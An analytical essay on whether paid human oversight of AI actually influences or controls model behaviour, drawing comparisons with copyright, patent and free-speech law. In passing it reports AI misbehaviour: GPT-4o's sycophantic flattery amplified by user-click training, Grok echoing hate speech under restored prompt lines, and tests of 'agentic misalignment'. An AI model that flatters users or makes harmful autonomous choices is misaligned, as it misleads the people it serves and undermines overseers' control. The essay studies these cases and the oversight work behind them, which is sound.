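# Whether Costly Human Oversight Shows Real Influence over AI Behaviour

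## What separates effort from influence in overseeing an AI model?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. Much of it is paid labour. The US developer Anthropic, in its *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes engaging workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the models. People can do a great deal of this work and have almost no influence on how a system behaves, though developers and users often cite it as proof that people steer the systems.

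Suppose a company pays for a thousand careful reviews of its chatbot's answers and stores them in a folder that no engineer opens. The reviews don't change how the chatbot answers. Now suppose an engineer spends a few seconds adding "Answer only in French" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places in front of every conversation. Nearly every answer changes. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that editing a system prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update of the model.

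In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its ChatGPT chatbot, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in-house experts had spent time talking to the model before launch, and some had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thought had probably amplified the flattery. Clicks that took users a second each plausibly influenced the model's behaviour more than the experts' hours of conversation did.

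### How people make and oversee a language model

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the second stage, gives the name and the dates in office, then stops.

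That second stage, post-training, usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers written by people or other models. Feedback training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those picks. An algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the reference model, the version from before feedback training.

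Human ratings are only one influence on an AI model's behaviour. AI models now do part of the judging because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a model compares answers against it. For mathematics, training can reward answers that pass an automatic check, without any preference judgement. Developers have to decide how much weight to give each signal.

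People work on the model in three main places:

- **Rating.** Annotators score or compare answers, and their judgements feed training.
- **Red-teaming.** Testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. A fault they find stays in place until someone retrains the model, adds a safeguard or holds back the release.
- **Reviewing in use.** A reviewer checks an output or a proposed action, such as an AI reading of a hospital scan, and can override it, meaning reject or change it. The override alters that one result and leaves the model as it was.

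### Defining effort, influence and control

*Oversight effort* is the labour, time and money people put into rating, testing or reviewing an AI system. *Influence* is the difference between what the system does and what it would have done had their input been different or absent. *Control* is influence that moves behaviour in the direction the overseer intended.

Influence is therefore a counterfactual, a claim about a comparison between two situations of which usually only one happened. Write A and B for two possible human inputs, for instance a set of ratings and no ratings, and c for everything else: the starting weights, the other training data, the users' questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its behaviour is best described as a set of probabilities. The comparison is between

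P(behaviour | A, c) and P(behaviour | B, c).

If a model behaves the same under A as it would under B, choosing A over B had no influence on its behaviour, whatever A cost. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 8% of test conversations without human ratings. If the figure is still 8% with them, the ratings had no influence on that behaviour, though they may have influenced another. If it falls to 2%, the overseers have control, given that they wanted safer advice. If it rises to 12%, the ratings still had influence, but in the opposite direction to the one the overseers wanted.

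Whether an action had influence depends on B, the alternative it is compared with. If OpenAI's testers had said nothing, the launch would presumably have gone ahead just as it did, so their remark had no influence on the decision compared with silence. Nobody knows whether a flat demand to stop the release would have changed the decision, because nobody made one. A person can have the power to change a decision and not use it forcefully enough, which is a different fault from having no power.

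Holding c fixed is hard in practice. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and afterwards OpenAI could say only that each *may* have contributed. xAI got closer to a clean comparison in July 2025, when its chatbot Grok began producing offensive replies on X. According to the team's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update had put retired instructions back into use for 16 hours. According to the Grok account's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the team then ran ablations, removing parts to see what changed, and traced the problem to three lines. These told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. The team said these lines led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings,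 including hate speech.

xAI is reporting on its own experiment, but it made the right comparison, testing the same model with and without the lines. The experiment also shows that very little effort can have a lot of influence without giving control, since nobody at xAI says they wanted the result.

### The chain from judgement to behaviour

Human effort leads to control over an AI system only if five conditions hold. The human judgement must be informed, it must reach the system, and the system must change in response to it. The change must also be in the intended direction, and it must last.

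In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a related list. They argue that an overseer needs four things to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes attention as well as will. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars on an uneventful shift may be unable to stay alert, however good their intentions. Causal power excludes what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The overseer whose reviews sit unread in a folder also lacks causal power.

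Their list best fits a person at a control panel. An annotator's judgement affects the model's behaviour only through a training process, and it can be lost at each step. It may never reach a final model at all, and Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of preference data is "wasted" in this way. He describes a contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries, where the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Total spending includes the discarded batches.

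Sensitivity can change while the effort stays the same. OpenAI believed that its main reward signal had been limiting flattery and that the April changes together weakened that signal's influence, though the work put into the signal remained.

It is easy to overlook whether a change lasts. Someone at xAI had retired the old Grok instructions, but a later code update restored them. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2026 that training its model on documents about the model's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its conduct, and that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Models had written those documents, so humans contributed mostly by deciding what they should be about.

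An invented example shows how the links combine. Nurses review 1,000 answers from a chatbot that gives advice on medicines. Each percentage below is the share of the remaining reviews that gets through the next link. The last column uses the same numbers, except that a software fault stops the reviews from reaching the training data.

| Link | Share that gets through | Reviews left | Reviews left with the fault |
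|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement is informed | 80% | 800 | 800 |
| It reaches the training data | 50% | 400 | 0 |
| The model responds to it | 40% | 160 | 0 |
| The change goes the intended way | 90% | 144 | 0 |
| The change survives the next update | 75% | 108 | 0 |

The shares are multiplied together, so the total is zero if any share is zero. Doubling the work to 2,000 reviews raises the total from 108 to 216 in the working system but leaves it at zero in the faulty one. Better-trained nurses would not help the faulty system either, although a worried manager might well spend money on training.

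The arithmetic is cruder than real training, in which thousands of ratings act together and no one can trace the effect of a single review. It also hides a difference between the links. A reviewer has no influence if a judgement never reaches the model or the model does not respond to it, but still has influence, without control, if the judgement is mistaken or the change goes the wrong way. The 16 reviews that drop out at the fourth link, for example, make the chatbot worse.

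### One output or a general tendency

An overseer can influence a single output or a system's general tendency, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system or change how others use it. Their example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient. The correction may be decisive for that patient, but if nobody collects the corrections, the system will keep making the same mistake on similar scans, however many reports radiologists correct.

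A tendency shows up only as a rate over many cases, so a person can influence it without being able to point to any particular output that changed. Effort is also a poor guide to this kind of influence. Anthropic found that training a model on a small set of chat transcripts, in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, cut its rate of "agentic misalignment" (harmful choices a model makes while acting on its own with software tools) to zero on one test. The transcripts contained no tool use, so the effect had spread well beyond the situations in the training examples. The model might still make such choices in other settings, but few hospital reviewers could achieve as much with a year of overrides.

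Lowering the rate of an error from 8% to 2% is a real achievement, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is right. Someone who needs that answer to be right still needs a reviewer or some other way to check it.

### Meaningful human control

People debating weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention had already argued about how being present differs from being in control. The campaign group Article 36 proposed a principle of *meaningful human control*, under which humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the phrase, but it lacked a precise meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person who presses a button by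 reflex whenever a light comes on is a cause of what follows but has too little information, or too few options, to control it.

They propose two necessary conditions. One, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the form of this condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, for whom a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. A targeting system tracks the facts if it reports children at the target if and only if they are there. It must also track the commander's reasons, so that its behaviour would change to match if those reasons changed.

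This requires more than influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies without error, but was responding to snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Its makers' choice of pictures strongly influenced its answers, but those answers did not reflect their reason for choosing the pictures. The Grok instructions look like the same kind of failure, because the replies followed the wording but presumably not its purpose.

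*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one in this case meets the condition, however many people are involved.

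Neither condition depends on the amount of work or requires the person in control to be close to the action. A few designers who choose well could meet both, while a large review team might meet neither. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to be under meaningful human control even if it doesn't respond to its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or lawmakers. On that view, a chatbot could be under its developer's control while the annotators who rated its answers had almost none. Control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions.

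Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, finds that the theory also gives little account of cases where the relevant reasons, once weighed, do not favour any single action. If a hiring tool has to rank two candidates with quite different strengths, there may be no best answer for it to track, and in that case the employer's reasons do not settle which candidate it puts first.

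## Does copyright law count effort as authorship?

Judges have had to separate effort from contribution for much longer than AI developers have. Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work, so courts regularly have to decide whether someone who worked hard on something is its author. For much of the twentieth century, American courts disagreed about *sweat of the brow*, the theory that labour alone earns copyright, even in a plain list of facts. The US Supreme Court rejected it in 1991, in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*.

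### The telephone directory

Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, published a yearly directory of its customers. Feist published directories covering much wider areas and offered to pay for Rural's listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Rural could easily prove the copying because four of the fictitious customers it had planted in its directory appeared in Feist's.

The Court ruled for Feist, in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor that distinguished creating facts from discovering them. Census takers do not create the population figures they report, however much effort they put in, and the Court saw Rural's listings as facts of the same kind. Copyright does cover a compiler's selection or arrangement of facts if it is original, meaning that the compiler made it independently and that it has "at least some minimal degree of creativity". The Court described this bar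 as extremely low, but Rural did not meet it because it had listed every customer in alphabetical order, and state regulators required it to publish the listings anyway.

There was a fair argument for sweat of the brow. If a rival can copy a list for almost nothing, whoever gathered it may never recover the cost and may not compile another. O'Connor accepted that the outcome could look unfair. She answered that copyright exists to promote knowledge and that free use of facts helps it do so, whereas sweat of the brow would make every later compiler collect the same facts from scratch.

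The directory also fails a counterfactual test, though the Court did not frame the issue this way. If another company had served the same customers under the same regulations, its alphabetical list would have looked almost identical. Rural's staff therefore had almost no influence over the directory's form, though they did influence whether it existed.

### Two rights in the European Union

The EU's 1996 Database Directive deals with the same problem by creating two rights. Ordinary copyright covers a database whose selection or arrangement is the author's own creation. A second right, usually called the database right, goes to whoever makes a "substantial investment" in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. It lasts fifteen years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents.

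*Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012) concerned copyright in the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. Drawing up these lists takes a lot of skill. The English planners had to reconcile requests from the clubs with rules such as one against giving a club three home matches in a row. The EU's Court of Justice held that labour and skill alone could not justify copyright. The maker has to express creative ability through free choices in selecting or arranging the data, which is impossible where rules or technical constraints leave no room for choice. The effort of creating the data, in this case deciding who plays whom and when, does not count either.

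Separately from copyright, the EU's database right rewards investment, but only some kinds of it. The British Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of horses, jockeys and races, and the bookmaker William Hill put some of that information on its betting site. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that the right covers investment in finding existing material, checking it or presenting it, but not in creating it. The cost of drawing up the list of horses entered in a race therefore did not count.

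The Board had more say than anyone over which horses appeared on the list, yet that influence does not count towards the database right. European lawmakers thought some investment deserved protection, so they created a separate right for it, which does not make the holder an author. (The European Commission's 2005 evaluation could not show that this had led to more databases.) An AI developer could similarly report what it spent on human review without presenting the figure as evidence that the reviewers influenced the AI's behaviour.

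### Prompts and control

Image generators have shifted the argument from the effort of collecting facts to the effort of giving instructions. In the easiest case to decide, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine". *Thaler Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright* recounts that he named the machine as sole author and himself only as the claimant. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, because the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Because Thaler's application named no human author, the ruling did not settle how much a person must contribute. According to Mayer Brown (2026), neither the Office nor the courts have drawn a clear line.

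The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), written after more than 10,000 public comments, concludes that prompts alone, with the generators then available, do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt conveys an idea, but copyright protects only the expression of an idea, meaning the particular words, lines or colours. The generator fills in whatever the prompt leaves out and does not always follow the rest.

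Revising a prompt many times does not help a user claim authorship. Under *Feist*, time and expense are irrelevant. The Copyright Office also compares each new attempt to rolling dice again, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Office said its answer might change if generators came to follow prompts more closely. It also accepted that people can claim what they add in other ways, such as by feeding in their own drawing that remains visible in the output, or by editing and arranging the results.

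The Copyright Office defines "control" more strictly than the term is used in AI oversight. A user must determine the expressive details of a picture, and moving it in the intended direction is not enough.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He made it with the image generator Midjourney and applied to register the copyright that September, naming himself as sole author without mentioning the AI. The Copyright Office learned of Midjourney's role from press coverage. It refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and Allen sued.

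In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says he pictured women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera, and entered prompts 624 times to create the image. Each prompt produced four images in about a minute. He estimates that he spent an average of ten minutes studying each set to see which words had worked, then rewrote the prompt. Including the time to generate the images, that comes to 114.4 hours. He compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps missing the point, and notes that the record for takes of one scene is 148.

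Allen had also retouched the picture in Photoshop, and the Office was willing to consider registering those changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated. He declined, so the dispute is about the generated part.

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its full reply in January 2026, in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. The collector doesn't become the painter, even after a great many attempts. People who direct others can be authors, and the Office cites a man who assembled a series of maps and told a printer in such detail how to combine them that the printer only had to carry out his directions. By contrast, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code,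 because the programmers worked out how to make the software do it.

The brief then argues that Midjourney behaved more like the programmers. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" gave twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears and one with an ear missing. Midjourney warned in its own instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably put a cake in the picture. These examples hold the prompt fixed and vary the random starting point, which is a sensible way to test how much a prompt determines the image. But the prompts are other people's, and mostly short. Allen refused to disclose his, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick, so the Office couldn't test them.

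Allen treats the number of prompts as evidence of his control. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes the opposite, reasoning that someone who controlled the picture would not have needed 624 attempts. Allen's complaint offers some support for the Office's view, since he writes both that Midjourney "simply followed" his instructions and that it sometimes ignored parts of them.

Repetition by itself adds little influence. Suppose the prompts settled only the general subject, and Allen influenced everything else by choosing among the results. At four images per prompt, he had 2,496 to choose from. Picking one provides about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 2,048 possibilities. Doubling the number of prompts, and the hours, would add the equivalent of one more question.

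Allen would object that his choices were informed, because he studied what each word did and where it worked best before writing the next prompt. The Office answers that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. They could both be right, since the early prompts may have influenced the picture by teaching Allen how to write the later ones, without changing the software. The obvious way for Allen to show this would have been to disclose the prompts.

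### The camera analogy

Allen's main precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a company that copied the portrait argued that photographs were made by a machine and had no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed and called the portrait the product of Sarony's "intellectual invention", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that Allen stresses in his motion for judgment that Sarony relied on a camera and assistants. Allen also says in his complaint that photographers may take hundreds of pictures and keep only one.

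The Office agrees that using a machine does not rule out authorship. It notes that Sarony posed Wilde, chose the costume and draperies, and arranged the light, so those features of the portrait came from him. Photographers get no credit for features that did not come from them. In a case about a photo of a father carrying his daughter piggyback, the court held that the photographer had no claim to the pose or the clothes.

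Chance is harder for the Office to deal with. A tourist who photographs a passing parade controls little of what appears in the frame, yet few would deny that the tourist owns the copyright. Allen cites a 1951 court opinion suggesting that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. The Office replies that the slip would at least have come from the engraver's own hand. It also quotes Allen's concession that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

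Much of this argument confuses how much creativity a work needs with whose creativity it is. Under *Feist*, a work needs very little. The Office never said that the picture lacked creativity. It objected over whose creativity it was, and a low threshold does not settle that.

No court had ruled on the question by late spring. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described Allen's case as still pending on 28 May, and McBrayer, in *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reported on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that someone made with seven prompts. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, it shouldn't matter that Allen used 624 prompts and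 the character's creator used seven.

### A slice of cheese

In the same month as its 2025 report, the Office registered a picture made entirely of AI-generated material. *A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows a woman with a melting slice of cheese on her head. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, generated a starting image. He then marked an area, had the software regenerate only that area, and kept the version he wanted, repeating this about 35 times. The Office refused registration at first but granted it after Keirsey documented the process. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material, but not the individual pieces.

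Keirsey made far fewer attempts than Allen, but each choice he made stayed in the picture while he made the next. Allen, as the Office describes it, could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. If we assume, for comparison, that each of 35 regions offered four versions, Keirsey could have reached 4³⁵ different pictures, or about a billion trillion, against Allen's 2,496. Choices that build on one another give far more influence for the same labour than repeated attempts at the whole picture.

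The Office had made a similar distinction in 2023 for *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova. It registered the text and the way the book combined text and pictures, but refused to treat Kashtanova as the author of the pictures, despite "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

### The case for crediting the prompter

Edward Lee, a law professor, is among those who think the Office is wrong about this. He has defended prompting as a form of authorship, arguing that a user's creative choices can meet the law's modest standard even when the software supplies many of the details. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that he filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025.

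Allen makes a stronger argument in his complaint. He writes that if Midjourney's training data had been different, he would have kept revising until he got the image he had in mind. This is a claim about influence: the result depended on what Allen wanted, because if he had wanted sailors instead of singers, he would have rejected these pictures and kept others. The Office can accept this and still answer that many different pictures would have satisfied him, and that Midjourney determined which one he got.

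Chinese courts have been more willing to credit the user. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), a blogger had reposted, without permission, a picture of a young woman that Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Beijing Internet Court held that Li had contributed intellectually to the picture by choosing and ordering the prompts, setting the parameters and revising the results, and that the picture reflected his personal choices. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. Using many prompts isn't enough, however. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over AI-generated designs for a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant could not show through records of the process what he had contributed. Allen's secrecy about his prompts might have hurt him in China too.

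The United Kingdom gives works with no human author fifty years of copyright protection. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Of these copyright rules, this one comes closest to rewarding organisation and investment. The Act defines a film's producer in much the same words.

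Even so, it does not credit everyone who affects the result. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court had to decide who authored the on-screen images in a video game of pool. The player's shots change every frame, but the judge chose the designer, who had devised the game's appearance and rules and written the program. It is unclear whether a court would treat someone like Allen as the player or the designer. The rule may not last, since a UK government consultation opened in December 2024 included the option of abolishing it.

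### Conceiving an invention and carrying it out

Patent law divides the work differently. American courts distinguish *conception* from *reduction to practice*. Conception is the formation in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea is definite enough if someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. Reduction to practice means building the invention or showing that it works. Only people who contribute to conception are inventors.

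*Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), a patent case, shows that substantial labour may not make someone an inventor. Researchers at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with a compound called AZT, and sent samples to scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, who tested it against the live virus in human cells. The tests were difficult and important, but for five of the six patents in dispute, the appeals court held that the government scientists were not joint inventors. The company's researchers had already formed the complete idea, and the tests only confirmed that it worked.

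The US Patent and Trademark Office applied the same standard to AI in guidance issued in November 2025. According to Mayer Brown's summary, an AI system cannot be an inventor, but human inventors may use one. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and inventorship depends on whether a person conceived the invention. Someone who gives the software a problem and accepts whatever design comes back has a weak claim, while someone who already has the whole design in mind and uses the software for the routine details has a strong one, even if the software did nearly all the work.

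### Who determined the form of the result

The result for Allen's picture would differ under each of the copyright rules. Only the American entry below reflects an actual decision, which a court may still overturn.

| Rule | What the claimant must have done | Allen's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright, as the Office reads it | Determined the expression | No claim to the generated image; a possible claim to his edits |
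| EU copyright | Made free and creative choices that show in the work | Doubtful, unless he could trace features of the image to his choices |
| Chinese copyright | Put in intellectual input, and be able to show it | Good, if he disclosed his prompts |
| UK rule on computer-generated works | Undertaken the necessary arrangements | Unclear; the author could be Allen or Midjourney's maker |

The 114 hours don't settle the question under any of these rules. All but the EU database right credit the person whose decisions gave the result its form, though they differ on which decisions count. American and European copyright law requires those decisions to show in the finished expression. Chinese courts give more weight to the choices a user makes along the way, and the British rule credits whoever set the process up. Patent law credits the person who had the complete idea, even if other people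 carried it out. The EU database right protects investment, regardless of who shaped the result.

The copyright test is too strict to apply directly to AI oversight. Annotators whose ratings make a chatbot's advice safer have control over its behaviour, but they wrote none of its sentences and could not claim authorship of them. The kind of evidence required under the test is still useful. Allen could have helped his case by showing which features of the picture changed when he changed his wording. Similarly, a developer can show how its annotators affect a model's behaviour by training the model with and without their ratings.

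## Does training a model make its developer the author or speaker of its outputs?

Jason Allen typed prompts into a finished model. If he can't claim the outputs as his own, perhaps the model's developer can, because the developer does far more. It chooses the training data, pays annotators to compare answers, and keeps adjusting the model until the results are acceptable.

American lawyers dispute whether the developer owns the model's weights or outputs under copyright law, and whether the outputs count as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from most government restrictions. Both sides mostly agree that training gives a developer a lot of control over how a model generally behaves and little over what it writes in a particular answer. They disagree about which kind of control, if any, the law should require.

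### Who writes the weights

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examine whether AI companies can enforce the conditions they attach to their models. Such conditions would usually rest on copyright, but Henderson and Lemley conclude that the companies probably hold no copyright in either the weights or the outputs. They think that if anyone has a claim to an output, it is more likely the user who wrote the prompt.

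A training program sets the billions of numbers in a file of weights. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can exert "significant control over downstream model behaviors", but not fine-grained control over the individual numbers. They contrast weights, which have no readable version written by a person, with ordinary software. Companies distribute most programs as ones and zeros that people can't readily understand, but copyright still covers them because a compiler produced them from code that a programmer wrote.

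They also object that the weights work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation. A developer might instead claim the training data as an original compilation, but under *Feist* taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Deliberate filtering might qualify, but the resulting right would cover the selection of data and would probably not extend to the model's answers.

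Human choice is most visible in fine-tuning. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a model trained to express a particular political viewpoint. Developers typically collect data reflecting the desired views, then update the weights until the model is more likely to give answers consistent with them. Henderson and Lemley count this as "*some* level of control" over outputs. For copyright purposes, though, they consider the human intervention "equally, or perhaps more, abstract" compared with writing a prompt, because the chosen data guide the process to some extent but the training program determines the values of the weights.

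That seems right about authorship, but it would describe influence poorly. A prompt affects one conversation, whereas political fine-tuning can affect every conversation on the subject. The trainer is further than the prompter from any given sentence but has much more effect on the model's behaviour overall. Henderson and Lemley note that a model learns most of its behaviours through automated training, though researchers can sometimes edit a particular behaviour directly.

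Patent officials made a similar distinction in guidance from February 2024, which they have since replaced. According to Henderson and Lemley, someone who trained a system to elicit a particular solution to a specific problem might count as an inventor, but "owning or overseeing" the system was not enough.

### The developer as editor

The free-speech case for developers relies on a different precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered two state laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expression. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets the objectives of alignment training (which is meant to make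 the model behave as the company wants), and builds guardrails against outputs such as hacking instructions.

Barthold argues that people already see it this way, citing the uproar in early 2024 over Google's Gemini image generator, which produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He thinks people blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the outputs. Google did respond by pausing the generation of images of people. The episode shows that Google's choices influenced the images and that it could stop them. It is weaker evidence that Google controlled them, since presumably no one there wanted the generator to depict Nazis as Black.

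A platform's moderators choose among posts that people have already written, while a chatbot's guardrails affect sentences that don't exist yet. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in her separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

Barthold answers with *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade even though they let in almost anyone and did not edit what the marchers said. He adds that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land. Barthold thinks a human choice at any point in the chain is enough, provided the end product is expressive.

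Developers could meet this standard easily, so meeting it would be weak evidence of their influence. A company that picked its training data carelessly and never read an answer would meet it just as easily as one that spent years on feedback training.

Another argument does not depend on any choice by the developer. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first having to request it from the post office. Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out that the foreign governments sending it had doubtful speech rights, but that this did not matter because the recipients had their own rights. He argues that chatbot users are in the same position. Barthold also puts this argument ahead of the one about editorial choices.

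Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had taken a similar view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They thought that the rights of a program's creators might protect its output, but gave more weight to users' rights to listen and to speak. A year later, Lemley and Henderson denied that developers own their models' outputs. The two positions are compatible because, as they say in a footnote, constitutional protection may require a different level of human control from copyright.

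### Knowing what one has said

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy, writing in the *Stanford Law Review*, propose a test they call "speech certainty". As Navaroli (2026) summarises it in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Austin and Levy conclude that no algorithm trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce error) produces protected speech, whether it is a spam filter or a chatbot.

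Pollock passes this test more easily than an AI developer. He may not have known where the paint would land, but he could look at the canvas before he exhibited it. A developer sees almost none of its chatbot's answers before users do. On this view, human review could make a legal difference, because a company whose staff read and approved every answer before sending it would presumably know what it was saying. Reviewing even a large sample of answers after they were sent would not help.

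Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating through it. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, base their argument on intent. A painting on an easel is speech because someone meant to convey something by it, whereas paint that spills onto a sheet of paper is not. They grant that developers have some control over "the general types of outputs" but not over specific ones. They add that developers don't want a general-purpose model to convey a particular message, since that would make it less useful. They quote Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that models are "grown more than they are programmed" and compared a model's architecture to a trellis.

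They also argue that models understand nothing of what they produce, but their point about developers doesn't depend on this. Even if a model understood its answer perfectly, its developer would not have known the answer in advance.

Atkinson and colleagues' argument is weakest for models trained for a purpose. They say that protection becomes more likely the more "directed" a model is, and they set aside the case of a malevolent developer who uses fine-tuning to make harmful behaviour more likely. But a developer who wants a safer model uses the same techniques. The political models are also a problem for their argument, because the developer intends a message, though not the specific words. If direction is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much feedback training is enough, and they give no way to measure it. Barthold sees no good place to draw that line, and treats this as a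 reason not to require human choice in each output.

### What courts have decided

The leading American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, aged fourteen, died by suicide after months of intimate exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued Character Technologies. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that the suit targeted expressive content and that users had a right to receive it.

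Outside groups urged the judge, Anne Conway, to reach opposite answers. In a joint brief, the digital-rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology said that a chatbot's outputs can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that since copyright doesn't protect material that no human created, the First Amendment shouldn't either.

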